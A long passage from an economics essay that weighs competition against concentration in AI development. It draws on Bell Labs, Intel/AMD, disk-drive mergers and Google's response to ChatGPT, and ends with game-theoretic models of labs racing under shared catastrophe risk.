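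*Competition and Innovation* (Shapiro, 2012) makes a similar distinction. A firm has a motive to innovate if it can win or protect profitable sales by offering customers something better, and if it can keep enough of the benefit before others copy it. Neither condition directly concerns the number of firms in the market. Shapiro treats a firm's ability to innovate separately, and thinks modern capital markets have weakened Schumpeter's argument that large firms can pay for research more easily.

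Plenty of cash can also weaken a firm's motive to move faster. An early version of the inverted-U paper by Aghion and colleagues predicted that firms may innovate more when under pressure from debt, especially where competition is weak. A developer with large computing bills may need a better model to pay them, while one with comfortable profits can wait.

### Would antimonopoly rules slow AI down?

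Goldstein and Salib argue that some market power is good for AI progress because it rewards the companies that advance the frontier. The leaders earn extra profits until followers catch up, and then have to innovate again. Goldstein and Salib think today's level of concentration, with about four companies in the lead, may be close to the best for innovation, and that the right policy for now may be to do nothing.

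Goldstein and Salib most strongly oppose treating AI as a public utility, where the government lets a single company dominate and regulates its prices and quality. Leading researchers disagree about which methods will work, so a regulator would have trouble choosing what the company should build. Goldstein and Salib would rather let many companies make large bets, most of which will fail. They also oppose giving developers' profits to users, because developers now spend those profits on research. They think proposals that add competitors fit their argument better, though they doubt that a government-funded lab would achieve much.

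Goldstein and Salib credit the idea of a "sweet spot" between too much and too little competition to Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt's 1992 growth model. As Aghion and colleagues explain in the 2005 paper, that model predicts only that competition reduces innovation, by reducing the rents that reward it. The sweet spot, or inverted U, comes from the later work, so Goldstein and Salib's case depends on the mixed evidence for it.

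A simple calculation supports their view of followers. Suppose a developer earns 100 a year in profit from its old model and would earn 150 from a new one. A secure monopolist that skips a year's release loses 50. Now suppose followers have already matched the old model, so it earns nothing, and would match the new one six months after its release. A developer that skips the release then loses six months of profit at 150 a year, or 75.

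Followers therefore give this developer a stronger reason to release the new model, as long as they take more than four months to match it. If they took only three, skipping the release would cost about 38, less than the monopolist's 50. Goldstein and Salib put the lag at about six months, which by this calculation is long enough for followers to strengthen the incentive to release. But the calculation assumes that profits disappear as soon as a follower catches up, whereas many customers stay with a developer they like.

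### Does competition lower the return to capability?

Gui and Dai (2026), in *Power Couple?*, reach a result that seems to favor concentration. They ask whether AI growth will lead to more renewable energy or more use of fossil fuels. In their model, a policymaker first chooses how much renewable power to make available. A developer then chooses a capability level x between 0 and 1, where 1 is the highest level that present methods can reach. The developer's profit is:

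θx^λ – ckx^(1 + α)

The first term is revenue. Customers would pay θ for a model at the frontier, and λ sets how steeply that amount rises with capability. The second term is the cost of energy. A model at the frontier requires an amount k of energy at an average price c, and α sets how steeply energy use rises with capability.

If λ is at least 1 + α, revenue rises at least as fast as energy use, so in a large enough market the developer profits most by going all the way to the frontier. For the United States, Gui and Dai estimate λ at 3.46, 1 + α at about 2.47 and θ at $109 billion. At their fossil-energy price, reaching the frontier costs about $29 billion in energy and yields a profit of about $80 billion. Half that capability brings in about $10 billion in revenue and costs $5 billion in energy, for a profit of $5 billion.

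Gui and Dai then add a second developer. The two developers choose their capability levels and then their prices. Gui and Dai argue that each developer gains less from added capability because the two share the market and compete on price, so each gives more weight to energy costs. In the paper's numerical experiments, competition can lead at least one developer to run entirely on renewable power.

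Competition restrains developers only in a market of intermediate size. A small market supports only one developer, and in a large one two developers both work at the frontier and use fossil power. Gui and Dai put the upper limit of the intermediate range at $170.5 billion for the United States and cite American AI investment of about $286 billion in 2025, so by their figures competition would no longer restrain American developers.

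The pricing formulas also show that competition affects the leader and the follower differently. In the next table, a monopolist's revenue is 100, and each developer in turn makes its model 10% more valuable to customers.

| Developer | Revenue now | Revenue with the better model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monopolist | 100 | 110 | 10 |
| Leader, with a rival model worth half as much | 65 | 76 | 11 |
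| Leader, with a rival model worth 90% as much | 17 | 32 | 15 |
| Follower, with a model worth half the leader's | 8.2 | 8.3 | 0.2 |

Competition lowers the leader's revenue but raises its gain from a further improvement, especially when the rival is close behind. Competition lowers the follower's gain to almost nothing, because a model closer to the leader's would provoke harder price competition.

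The leader may still decide that the frontier isn't worth the cost. In the $109 billion American market, a leader whose rival offers 90% as much value would take in about $18 billion, less than the $29 billion it would pay for energy. If the rival offered half as much value, the leader would take in about $71 billion, easily enough to pay for the energy. In this example, close competition holds the leader back because it leaves too little revenue to cover the whole project, even though each improvement has become more valuable.

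Several of the model's assumptions limit what it can show about speed. It covers a single period with a fixed frontier, so a developer can't reinvest its profits or advance the frontier. It counts only energy costs, although Gui and Dai note that including other costs would change how large the market has to be without changing the comparison between λ and 1 + α. They base θ largely on what investors put into AI, which may be very different from what customers will pay. Their estimate of λ for each region uses only three years of data, though other estimation methods also put the United States in the group where revenue rises faster than energy use.

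### AI that replaces labor

The replacement effect matters less when the new market is much larger than the old one. A monopolist that earns 100 from its old product gains 100 less than an entrant would from any innovation that makes that product worthless. This difference is two-thirds of the value of an innovation worth 150, but only 1% of the value of one worth 10,000.

AI that could do most people's jobs would open markets much larger than the ones developers sell to now. In Goldstein and Salib's scenario, four developers each have $10 trillion in revenue, and AI has automated only about 6% of the world economy by 2045. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 ran at an annual rate of $68 billion, less than 1% of each developer's revenue in that scenario. Nearly all the new revenue would come from work that people now do, where a developer has no existing sales to lose.

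A developer would probably reach that market through a series of models, and the replacement effect applies at each step. An incumbent gains two-thirds as much as an entrant would if each new model triples profit, but only a third as much if each raises profit by half. Rapid profit growth therefore weakens the effect even before AI can replace most labor.

High revenue is not enough, however, because the replacement effect depends on profit. At the 1% margin in Goldstein and Salib's scenario, each developer earns $100 billion a year. Alphabet is already earning operating profit at an annual rate of about $162 billion, mostly from search and advertising. If the new AI destroyed those businesses, Alphabet would earn less than it does now, while a developer with no other business would gain the full $100 billion. Alphabet would still want to build the AI if its rivals were going to, since it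 would lose its old profits either way.

A monopolist would not have to accept a 1% margin. If Alphabet controlled this $10 trillion market and earned Google Cloud's current margin of 36%, it would make $3.6 trillion a year. Even if it lost all its present profits, waiting a year would cost it about $3.4 trillion. It would therefore have a strong reason to hurry, unless it feared that the AI might cause a catastrophe.

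## What happened to innovation in earlier concentrated industries?

In economic theory, a dominant firm has reasons both to speed up innovation and to delay it, so it helps to look at what dominant firms have done. Bell Labs and Google are the best-known examples of a monopoly paying for great inventions. Economists have estimated how concentration affected innovation in computer processors and hard disk drives. In each industry, it matters whether profits from market power funded the work, whether rivals changed the pace of research, and whether other companies could use the results. An industry can advance slowly if nobody else can build on its leader's inventions, even when the leader invents a great deal.

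### Bell Labs and the 1956 decree

For most of the twentieth century AT&T and its subsidiaries, the Bell System, provided most American telephone service. One subsidiary, Western Electric, made the equipment. In 1925 AT&T and Western Electric set up Bell Labs to do their research. The local telephone companies paid AT&T a percentage of their revenue, and part of that money went to basic research. Western Electric paid for the development of new equipment and recovered the cost through its prices. Regulators set telephone rates to cover such costs plus a return on investment, so subscribers ultimately paid for the research.

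A company with competitors risks losing customers if it adds the cost of long-term research to its prices. Most AT&T subscribers had no other telephone company to choose, so its researchers could work for years on problems with no immediate commercial use. They invented the transistor in 1947. But regulators also limited AT&T's profits, so this funding was more like a small charge on every telephone bill than monopoly profit that the company chose to reinvest.

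In 1949 the US government sued Bell, accusing it of shutting other manufacturers out of the market for telephone equipment. The 1956 consent decree that settled the case let Bell keep Western Electric but required it to license all its existing patents without charge, including those unrelated to telephones. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) uses the decree to test whether Bell's control of its patents had held other inventors back. It matches Bell's patents with similar ones owned by other companies and compares how much later innovation built on each.

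Free licensing led to a lasting increase in innovation that built on Bell's patents. "How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation: Bell Labs and the 1956 Consent Decree", a working paper by Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), put the increase at 17% relative to comparison patents. Young and small companies accounted for most of the increase.

All of the increase came from outside telecommunications. An electronics company could use a free Bell patent in a radio or a computer and sell the product to anyone. The patents were free for telephone equipment too, but a company that made telephone exchanges had no market for them, because it had to sell to Bell's local companies, which bought from Western Electric. Part of the increase may also have come because the decree confined Bell to telecommunications, so companies in other industries no longer had to fear that Bell would become their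 competitor.

The study measures what other companies did with inventions that already existed. It can't show whether Bell would have invented the transistor sooner or later with competitors, because there was no second American telephone system to compare it with. It also doesn't show how losing royalties affected Bell's own research. Little of Bell Labs' money came from royalties, so the decree left most of its funding in place, which would not be true for a company that relied on selling its inventions.

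Alphabet, with its search profits, is the closest modern equivalent to AT&T as a steady source of research money. The comparison with AI is weakest on patents. A patent describes an invention publicly, so Bell's competitors could already read about the inventions they were not allowed to use. Frontier developers protect their work mainly by keeping trained parameters and training methods secret, so free patent licenses would give their competitors very little. Open-weight models do roughly what the 1956 consent decree did, by letting small companies build on expensive research without paying for it.

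### Intel with and without AMD

The processor industry is a better test of how one rival affects the pace of research. Between 1993 and 2004, Intel and AMD sold about 95% of the processors in personal computers. In *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?*, Goettler and Gordon (2011) estimated how fast processors would have improved if AMD had never existed.

Goettler and Gordon built a model of the processor market. In each quarter, Intel and AMD choose a price and a research budget, and customers decide whether to buy a processor now or wait for a better one. Research makes an improvement more likely but doesn't guarantee it. Goettler and Gordon used 48 quarters of data on prices, sales, costs, research spending and processor speed to estimate how much customers would pay for a faster chip and how much speed each firm got for its research money. Then they removed AMD from the model and calculated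 what Intel would have done.

The result depends on processors being durable goods, which customers use for years. In 2004, 82% of PC purchases replaced an older machine. A customer whose processor is as fast as the newest one has no reason to buy again, so a monopolist that stopped improving its chips would soon sell only to first-time buyers. It therefore has to compete with the chips it has already sold. Without AMD, Intel would still have faced this competition, and it could have charged more for each upgrade.

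Goettler and Gordon report the pace of innovation in steps per quarter. The last column of the table is based on the assumption that each step makes the best processor 20% faster.

| Market | Steps per quarter | Months for speed to double |
|---|---|---|
| Intel and AMD | 0.599 | 19 |
| Intel alone | 0.624 | 18 |
| Two firms as strong as Intel | 0.501 | 23 |
| Planner who maximizes the total benefit to customers and firms | 0.869 | 13 |

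Intel alone would have innovated 4.2% faster than Intel and AMD together. Over ten years, that would have added one extra step of improvement, making its best processor about 20% faster. But research spending would have doubled, from $830 million a quarter for the two firms to $1.67 billion for Intel alone.

Two equally strong firms would have innovated most slowly, because they would have competed so hard on price that neither earned much from a better chip. Even the monopolist would have spent only a quarter as much on research as the planner, because a firm ignores the benefits that go to customers.

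In this model, a firm can always pay for research that it expects to be profitable. Intel does more research without AMD because each upgrade earns it more, and having more cash makes no difference. The result supports the idea that expected rents motivate research, but it isn't evidence that firms can fund research sooner from retained profits than from investors.

Without AMD, the best processors would have improved slightly faster, but customers would have been worse off. Prices would have been 50% higher, and consumers would have lost $12 billion a year even after counting the benefit of faster innovation. People would also have kept their processors longer, so the typical processor in use would have fallen further behind the best one. When they did upgrade, the new chip would on average have been 5.1 times as fast as the old one, compared with 3.6 times with AMD competing.

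In 2009, Intel paid AMD $1.25 billion to settle claims that it had rewarded computer makers for buying only from Intel. Goettler and Gordon simulated such exclusion by reserving part of the market for Intel. Simulated innovation was fastest, at 4.8% above the actual pace, when AMD was shut out of half the market. It was slightly slower when AMD was shut out entirely.

Other conditions would reverse the main result. If first-time buyers arrived much faster, a monopolist could sell to them without improving its product, and two competing firms would innovate more. The result would also reverse if customers cared a lot about quality and little about price.

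Innovation also depends on how easily the firm that is behind can learn from the leader. Intel and AMD licensed each other's technology, which kept either from getting far ahead. If the two firms had been equally strong and learning had been only 40% as effective as Goettler and Gordon estimated, innovation would have been about 11% faster under competition than under a monopoly. With no learning, the weaker firm would eventually have given up, and the leader would then have innovated more slowly.

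Several of these conditions look different in AI. Developers mostly sell access by the month or by the query, so a monopolist could keep charging customers who are content with last year's model without releasing anything better. Many customers are also buying AI for the first time, as Anthropic's rapid growth suggests, and customers with difficult work pay far more for the best model. In Goettler and Gordon's economic model, fast growth and a strong preference for quality both favor competition.

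Durability alone does not settle the question, though. When Goettler and Gordon let processors lose up to 20% of their quality each quarter, innovation slowed in both markets, and more with two firms than with one. Open-weight models are durable in much the same way as processors. Anyone who has downloaded one can use it indefinitely, so a developer that wants to charge for a new model has to offer something better than the models people already have.

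### Hard disk drives

The disk-drive industry actually went through the kind of consolidation that Goettler and Gordon considered hypothetically for processors. About a dozen companies made hard disk drives worldwide in 1996, and by 2016 only three did: Seagate, Western Digital and Toshiba. *Mergers, Innovation, and Entry-Exit Dynamics* (Igami and Uetake, 2020) uses this history to estimate how innovation changes with the number of firms.

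Igami and Uetake built a model in which companies can leave the industry, invest in research, buy a competitor or carry on as they are. Each company considers what the others may do later. They used a model because simply comparing innovation before and after each merger could be misleading. A company may sell itself because its research is going badly, and its competitors may spend less on research because demand is falling. Either would make mergers look harmful even if they had no effect.

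One study found a plateau-shaped relationship between competition and innovation. Adding a competitor raises innovation when there are very few firms, but makes little difference once there are several. Innovation does not then fall as more firms enter, as it would if the relationship were an inverted U. The relationship also varied over time and with how productive a firm was, so no single number of firms was best in every case.

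When innovation rises with the number of competing firms and then levels off, the last few mergers do the most damage. Going from twelve firms to eleven hardly changes anyone's reason to innovate, while going from two to one may change it a great deal. Igami and Uetake's simulations supported the antitrust authorities' usual practice at the time. Igami wrote that a rule that stops mergers once three or fewer firms remain strikes "approximately the right balance".

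That conclusion changed between drafts. In the first, Igami and Uetake (2015) suggested that stricter merger rules could leave society worse off, because mergers had sometimes made the combined company more productive and research by separate companies did not fully make up for losing that gain. The number of competitors may also fall even if a merger is blocked, since a weak company may not survive on its own. Igami and Uetake (2016) recommended blocking mergers when five or fewer firms remained, and the published paper lowered that threshold to three. The threshold also takes account of prices and productivity, so three is not an estimate of how many firms produce the fastest innovation.

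Such changes are not surprising with so little data. A fall from twelve firms to three means only nine net departures in twenty years, during which the technology and the demand for it were also changing. It is also hard to infer companies' motives from their actions, because when companies react to each other's plans, the same conditions can lead to several outcomes. *Mergers, Innovation, and Entry-Exit Dynamics* avoids this problem by modeling companies as taking turns in random order, but a different order of moves might have given somewhat different estimates.

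The study is more useful on rivalry than on funding, because its companies, like Intel in Goettler and Gordon's model, do research when they expect it to be profitable. It is also less useful on whether outsiders could use the results. But a merger lets two companies combine their methods, which may be one reason some merged companies became more productive.

The history of disk drives suggests that newcomers can matter even when they are few. *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (Igami, 2011) studied manufacturers from 1981 to 1998, when established companies were slower than entrants to introduce new kinds of drive. One possible explanation is the replacement effect, in which established companies gain less from a new product because it replaces sales of their existing ones.

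If frontier AI has a similar plateau, a merger between two of about four leading developers would matter much more than a merger between two of a dozen followers. But the disk-drive industry was mature, and companies were leaving it while almost none entered. In AI, xAI caught up with the leaders in under two years. A merger does less lasting harm to competition when a well-funded newcomer can replace the lost competitor that quickly.

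### Google before ChatGPT

Google's search profits and its AI research grew over the same period. In *United States of America et al. v. Google LLC* (2024), the US District Court for the District of Columbia found that Google had used its monopoly power to charge more for search advertisements than competition would have allowed. Google's advertising revenue rose from nearly $47 billion in 2014 to over $146 billion in 2021, and its gross margin on search and related services stayed between 76% and 82% throughout.

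With that income, Google could afford research with no product to sell. It bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in 2014 and covered its losses for years. In 2017, a different group of Google researchers introduced the transformer, on which today's language models are built.

Google spent far more of its search revenue on protecting its position. In 2021 it paid Apple, phone makers and others more than $26 billion to make Google the default search engine on their products. The court found that this was nearly four times all of Google's other search-specific costs combined. For every $100 of advertising revenue, roughly $18 went on default placements and $5 on everything else specific to search. (General AI research, including DeepMind's, is probably not part of that $5.)

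These payments probably slowed innovation in search. The US District Court for the District of Columbia found, in its remedies opinion in *United States of America et al. v. Google LLC* (2025), that the payments gave Apple a reason not to build its own search engine and almost certainly discouraged new companies from entering. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that venture capitalists regarded search as a "no fly zone". The court attributed some of their reluctance to invest to Google's contracts, though building a search engine would have been difficult and expensive anyway.

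Google also faced limited pressure to improve its search engine. Jenner & Block's *Key Takeaways from United States v. Google*, a law firm's summary of the 2024 opinion, describes an internal Google study which found that the company could lower the quality of its search results without losing revenue. Google kept improving its product anyway, and the court credited it with consistent innovation and the best search engine in the industry. Its profits were large enough to pay for default placement, better search and long-term AI research.

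Google let everyone use its most important AI invention when it published the transformer paper, and OpenAI built its GPT models on that design. Outside investors funded OpenAI, including more than $13 billion from Microsoft by late 2023. That is about half of what Google paid for default placements in 2021 alone. OpenAI therefore didn't need monopoly profits of its own, or an income close to Google's, to turn the invention into a popular chatbot, although Microsoft's money came partly from an older business with market power.

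### Google's response to ChatGPT

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2017 | Google researchers publish the transformer paper |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| February 2023 | Google brings out its own chatbot, Bard |
| May 2023 | Google demonstrates AI-written answers in Search |
| 2024 | Google introduces AI Overviews, which summarize search results |

ChatGPT came out more than five years after the transformer paper, but Google responded to it in less than three months. IMD, a business school, quotes a *New York Times* report that ChatGPT's arrival was "akin to pulling the fire alarm" for Google.

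Google's chatbot Bard ran on a smaller version of LaMDA, a language model the company had announced in 2021, according to eMarketer's *Driven by ChatGPT Microsoft and Google debut the next generation of search*. Google could not have developed a chatbot from nothing in three months, so ChatGPT's most immediate effect was on when Google released its technology. The dates alone don't show how much faster Google's research went afterward.

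At first Google kept its chatbot, Bard, apart from Search, its most profitable product. eMarketer noted that its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, did not mention any plans to put Bard into the search engine. But by May, Fortune (2023) reported, Google was demonstrating a version of Search that wrote its own answers and could produce a buying guide for shoppers. Publishers worried that such answers could reduce visits to their websites. The answers could also have reduced clicks on the advertisements that pay for Search.

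So far the danger to Google's search business appears smaller than it might have seemed. The District Court found that American queries on Google Search had risen 1.5–2% since Google introduced AI Overviews. A Google executive testified that the Gemini app, Bard's successor, was not taking a significant share of queries from Search. People rarely used chatbots for the shopping queries that earn the most from advertising. But an Apple executive testified that Google searches in Apple's browser had fallen for the first time in 22 years, perhaps because of chatbots.

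Google's wealth helped it match its competitors' technology but did not win over the customers it had missed. At the 2025 hearing, witnesses described developers repeatedly overtaking one another, and the court found that Google's models had no distinct advantage in quality. Google estimated that in March 2025 Gemini received 140 million queries a day and ChatGPT received 1.2 billion.

Google also became more selective about what it shared. OpenAI asked for access to Google's search results so that ChatGPT could check its answers against current web pages, and Google declined. Google gave Meta such access and invested in Anthropic. A company can thus publish a scientific discovery while withholding the data and products that would make the discovery more useful to competitors.

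Investors who had avoided search were eager to fund chatbots. OpenAI raised $40 billion in 2025 at a valuation of $300 billion, and an expert witness for Google described capital for AI companies as plentiful. Cloud companies' capital spending also began to rise steeply in this period. Google's monopoly profits had paid for the transformer, but the spending race began only after a competitor showed how many people wanted to use products built on it.

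Competition may not be the only cause of that acceleration. ChatGPT gave Google a rival, but it also showed that hundreds of millions of people might use a chatbot and that many would pay for one. If Google had released a chatbot first and found the same demand, it would have had good reason to spend more on AI even without a competitor. Still, Google had a suitable language model in 2021 and waited until February 2023 to offer a chatbot to the public.

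## Do fewer developers slow the race if each has more money?

Google's response to ChatGPT suggests that a single rival can change how fast a company moves. Economists have modeled AI races in which moving faster raises the risk of a catastrophe that would hurt every developer. A merger leaves the remaining developers with fewer rivals, which should slow them down, but also with more money each, which could speed them up.

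### Cutting safety to win

Much of this work builds on *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In its model, teams compete to build a powerful AI first. Each team has a capability level, which reflects its talent, money and other resources, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.8, there is a 20% chance of a disaster that leaves everyone with nothing.

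Suppose two teams know each other's capability and care only about winning. A leader that is 0.2 ahead can choose a safety level of at most 0.2, because otherwise the other team could overtake it by cutting its own safety. The chance of disaster is then 80%, compared with 40% if the lead were 0.6. Extra money therefore makes this race safer if it goes to the leader and more dangerous if it goes to the follower.

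*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which extends the model, notes that a firm may prefer a rival's victory to a disaster. Such a firm has less reason to cut back on safety. Neither version shows what happens when the number of firms and their resources change together.

### Dividing a fixed pool of resources

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. If more firms share a fixed pool, they put more of it into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause doom. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. The extra resources also make AGI safer when the number of firms is below a critical level and firms can expect to gain from AGI, but more dangerous when the number is above that level and they can expect to lose from it.

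A simple example, separate from the paper, produces the same results. Each of N firms has resources R and spends a fraction x of them on speed, so it reaches AGI at a rate of Rx a year. If that firm gets there first, the probability of doom is also x. The winner earns 1 if there is no doom, and doom costs every firm 1. Firms value a payoff less the later it comes, at a discount rate of r a year. When AGI arrives, it is worth on average to each firm:

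A = (1 – x)/N – x

The first part is the firm's chance of winning without doom, and the second is its expected loss from doom. If one firm chooses y while the others choose x, its expected payoff is:

[Ry(1 – 2y) – (N – 1)Rx²] / [r + Ry + (N – 1)Rx]

To find the equilibrium, set the derivative with respect to y to zero and then let y equal x, since all firms are alike. The result is:

(1 – 4x)(r/(NR) + x) = xA

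If the industry's total resources NR stay fixed, the number of firms affects only A. More firms make A smaller, because each is less likely to win but would suffer just as much from doom. A firm then has less to gain from waiting for a safer AGI that a rival will probably build, so x rises.

If the number of firms stays fixed, their resources matter only through r/(NR). With exactly three firms, A is zero and x = 1/4 whatever their resources. With fewer than three, firms want AGI soon, and richer firms can put more into safety because AGI is coming quickly anyway. With more than three, each firm would like to postpone AGI, but the richer its rivals are, the less it can delay AGI by slowing down, so it puts more into speed.

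The table uses a discount rate of 5% and a pool that would produce AGI in two years on average if firms spent all of it on speed.

| Firms | Years to AGI | Risk of doom | Years, if each firm's resources double | Risk, if each firm's resources double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.8 | 14.5% | 8.6 | 11.6% |
| 2 | 9.0 | 22.1% | 4.7 | 21.4% |
| 3 | 8.0 | 25.0% | 4.0 | 25.0% |
| 4 | 7.6 | 26.5% | 3.7 | 26.8% |
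| 6 | 7.2 | 27.9% | 3.5 | 28.5% |

When four or more firms compete, all would be better off if AGI never arrived, yet they still race. Wioletta Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had raced, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins." *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a similar "suicide region", in which firms invest as fast as they can even though they expect to end up worse off.

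Assuming a fixed pool of resources leaves out the main argument for concentration, which is that fewer firms earn more in total. In the earlier Cournot example, two firms together earn 19% more than three. If profits were the industry's only resources, two firms in the simple example would reach AGI sooner than three (7.7 years instead of 8) and with less risk (22% instead of 25%). A single firm would have a third more to spend than three firms combined, but it would still take 11.3 years because it would put so much into safety.

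### What makes a lab accept a delay?

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) studies a "takeoff period" that starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses its research share, the fraction of its compute it uses to raise capability. It uses another 5% for safety and the rest to serve customers.

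Hazard is the chance of catastrophe per month. Adding it up over the whole period gives the cumulative hazard H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 – e^(–H). A slower takeoff gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability, but it also means living longer with each dangerous model. Gan calls the net reduction in H from one more month of delay the value of a month, V. A lab accepts the delay only if:

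V ≥ Nr + κ(N – 1)π

- N is the number of labs.
- r is the discount rate per month, which measures how much less a payoff is worth if it comes a month later.
- κ measures how much a head start matters. Each month of lead multiplies a lab's odds of winning the main commercial prize, compared with a given rival, by e^κ.
- π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to earn if there is no catastrophe.

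Each lab's research causes 1/N of the hazard, so a lab that delays alone for a month reduces the total by V/N. But it loses r because it is paid later, and κ(N – 1)π/N because it is less likely to win the prize. Multiplying both sides by N gives the condition.

A rule that slowed every lab equally would leave their chances of winning unchanged, so it would make sense for the group whenever V is at least r. A lab with no rivals would make the same choice. In Gan's main case, r is 0.25% and κ is 7.5%. With three labs, π is 50%, so a month's delay has to reduce H by 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%, before a competing lab would choose it. With two labs, π is 60% and the required reduction is 5%.

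| Labs | Reduction in H needed to accept a month's delay | Research share | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any number under a common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

These numbers illustrate a scenario and are not a forecast. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed that three labs would spend half their compute on research and chose κ to match, so the three-lab row is an input. Nobody has measured κ in the actual market. If κ were half as large, three labs would take 29.4 months.

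Competition for the prize and the shared danger reinforce each other. With both, three labs finish in 18 months. If speed had no effect on who won, they would take 55 months. If they still competed for the prize but each counted all the hazard from its own research, they would take about 37 months.

### What if each lab had more compute?

When Gan reduces the number of labs from three to two, each keeps the compute it already had, so a third of the industry's compute disappears. A real merger would probably keep most of it. To allow for that, multiply each lab's compute by m. In Gan's main case, a lab with research share x then takes T months, where:

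2^(T/12) = 1 + 1.83 × √(0.5/(mx))

Two labs choose a research share of about 10.7%. If they also had the third lab's compute, m would be 1.5, and at the same research share they would finish in about 25 months instead of 27.7.

But the labs would cut research from 10.7% of their compute to 7.1%, because in this model speed and hazard both depend only on m times x, the total compute that goes into research. Labs that were content with the old total would keep it, so the takeoff still lasts 27.7 months and the additional compute goes to customers.

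More compute speeds up the takeoff only when labs already put as much as they can into research. The most they can put in is 95%, because safety takes the other 5%. Four labs reach that limit, and with 1.5 times as much compute each, they would finish the takeoff in about 12.7 months instead of 14.6. Six labs would also be at the limit, so merging six into four would speed up the takeoff by nearly two months, but merging three into two would slow it by nearly ten months.

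Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that more resources always bring AGI sooner, because firms in their model can spend resources only on speed and safety, and a richer firm can buy more of both. In Gan's model, labs can also use compute to serve customers, and their safety research does not become more productive when total compute grows. More compute therefore changes nothing a lab cares about unless the lab was short of compute for research.

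The real situation is probably somewhere in between. Anthropic put roughly 60% of its compute spending into training in 2025. In Gan's model, a lab that far below the limit already moves as fast as it wants to. But the labs in the model gain nothing from serving customers, while Anthropic needs revenue from customers to pay for its next model. A real lab may therefore want to do more research than it can afford.

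### How dangerous the labs think AI is

Gan repeats the calculation with a 25% probability of catastrophe at full speed, and again chooses κ so that three labs spend half their compute on research. A month's delay now has to reduce H by only 1.7%. A common rule would cut the research share to 0.72% and the probability of catastrophe to 3.8%. By the arrival formula, takeoff would then take about 48 months. With two labs it would take about 27 months, almost the same as in the earlier calculation.

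That similarity depends on choosing a new κ. To keep three labs at the same speed when the danger is lower, κ has to fall from 7.5% to about 1%, so a head start matters much less. If labs instead compete as hard as in the main case but expect only a 25% risk, a month's delay is worth at most about 2% to them, far less than the 5% that two labs would require. With either two or three labs, every lab then goes to the 95% limit.

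| Risk at full speed | Strength of competition | Three labs | Two labs | Two labs with 1.5 times the compute each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | Main case | 18 months | 27.7 months | 27.7 months |
| 25% | Chosen to keep three labs at 18 months | 18 months | 27 months | 27 months |
| 25% | Same as in the main case | 14.6 months | 14.6 months | 12.7 months |

In the last row, merging three labs into two and combining their compute speeds up the takeoff, because the labs compete so hard and fear a catastrophe so little that only their compute limits them. Merging all three into one would still slow the takeoff, because a single lab has no rival to beat and even a small risk gives it a reason to wait.

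Labs in Gan's model consider only the harm they expect to suffer themselves and ignore harm to everyone else. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the risk are 5–10%. If labs expected a 10% risk at full speed and spent half their compute on research, a month's delay would be worth 0.63% to them. That is less than the 0.75% that discounting alone requires with three labs, so even without any contest for a prize, they would go faster than in the main case.

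### Does each additional rival make things worse?

Gan's results also depend on how hazard grows with the number of labs. In the main case, two labs create as much total hazard as three working at the same research share. If each lab instead adds a fixed amount of hazard, fewer labs slow the race much less. By Gan's formulas, two labs would take about 20 months, three 18 and four about 19. In the cases Gan calculated, total risk still rises with each additional lab because more labs are doing dangerous research.

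Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, finds that two competitors can be the most reckless number. Each decides how freely its AI may act. Looser restrictions make the AI more useful in the contest for a prize, and the least restricted AI determines the risk for everyone. If v is the value of the prize divided by the loss from a catastrophe, the incentive to loosen restrictions slightly is proportional to:

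(N – 1)v / (N(N + v))

With v at 0.1, this is 0.024 for two players, 0.022 for three and 0.018 for four. With more players, slightly loosening precautions is less likely to decide who wins. With v at 1, two and three players are equally reckless, and with v at 2, three are more reckless than two. Two is therefore the worst number only if players fear a catastrophe more than they want the prize. A single player is safer in every case because it has no competitors.

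Merging every lab in one country might still leave rivals abroad. Forethought expected a single Western project to end racing among Western labs but thought the effect on racing with China was unclear. Based on a model of competition between states, RAND, a research organization, suggests that states will continue to have incentives to develop AI faster. If a merged Western lab still had one equal rival abroad, takeoff would last 27.7 months in Gan's main case, not 69.

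### Sharing every discovery

Gan finds that if all labs published their capability findings immediately, they would slow to the pace a common rule would set. No lab could get ahead, so racing would not improve its chance of the prize. Each lab's research would also advance all the others, bringing everyone's arrival forward and raising the shared hazard in the same proportion. In choosing how much research to do, a lab would therefore weigh that hazard only against the discounting of a later prize, as the whole group would.

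Removing only the advantage of being first would slow the labs less than having them share everything. In the main case, they would take 55 months rather than 69, because each lab would ignore most of the danger its research posed to the others.

Real open-source releases fall well short of this. A developer that publishes its methods six months late has a six-month lead, and its private research gives it another reason to hurry. An open-weight model also reveals much less than its developer knows about how to train the next one. Foreign rivals can also read whatever domestic labs publish, which Gan leaves out.

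In Gan's analysis, labs slow down because they gain less from being first, even though they have just as much compute. This result is nearly the opposite of the view that open-weight models slow progress by taking away developers' profits.

### When two rivals hold back

In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would favor a pause if every competitor paused too. "I think so," he said. Anthropic's Dario Amodei agreed but doubted that anyone could enforce such a pause.

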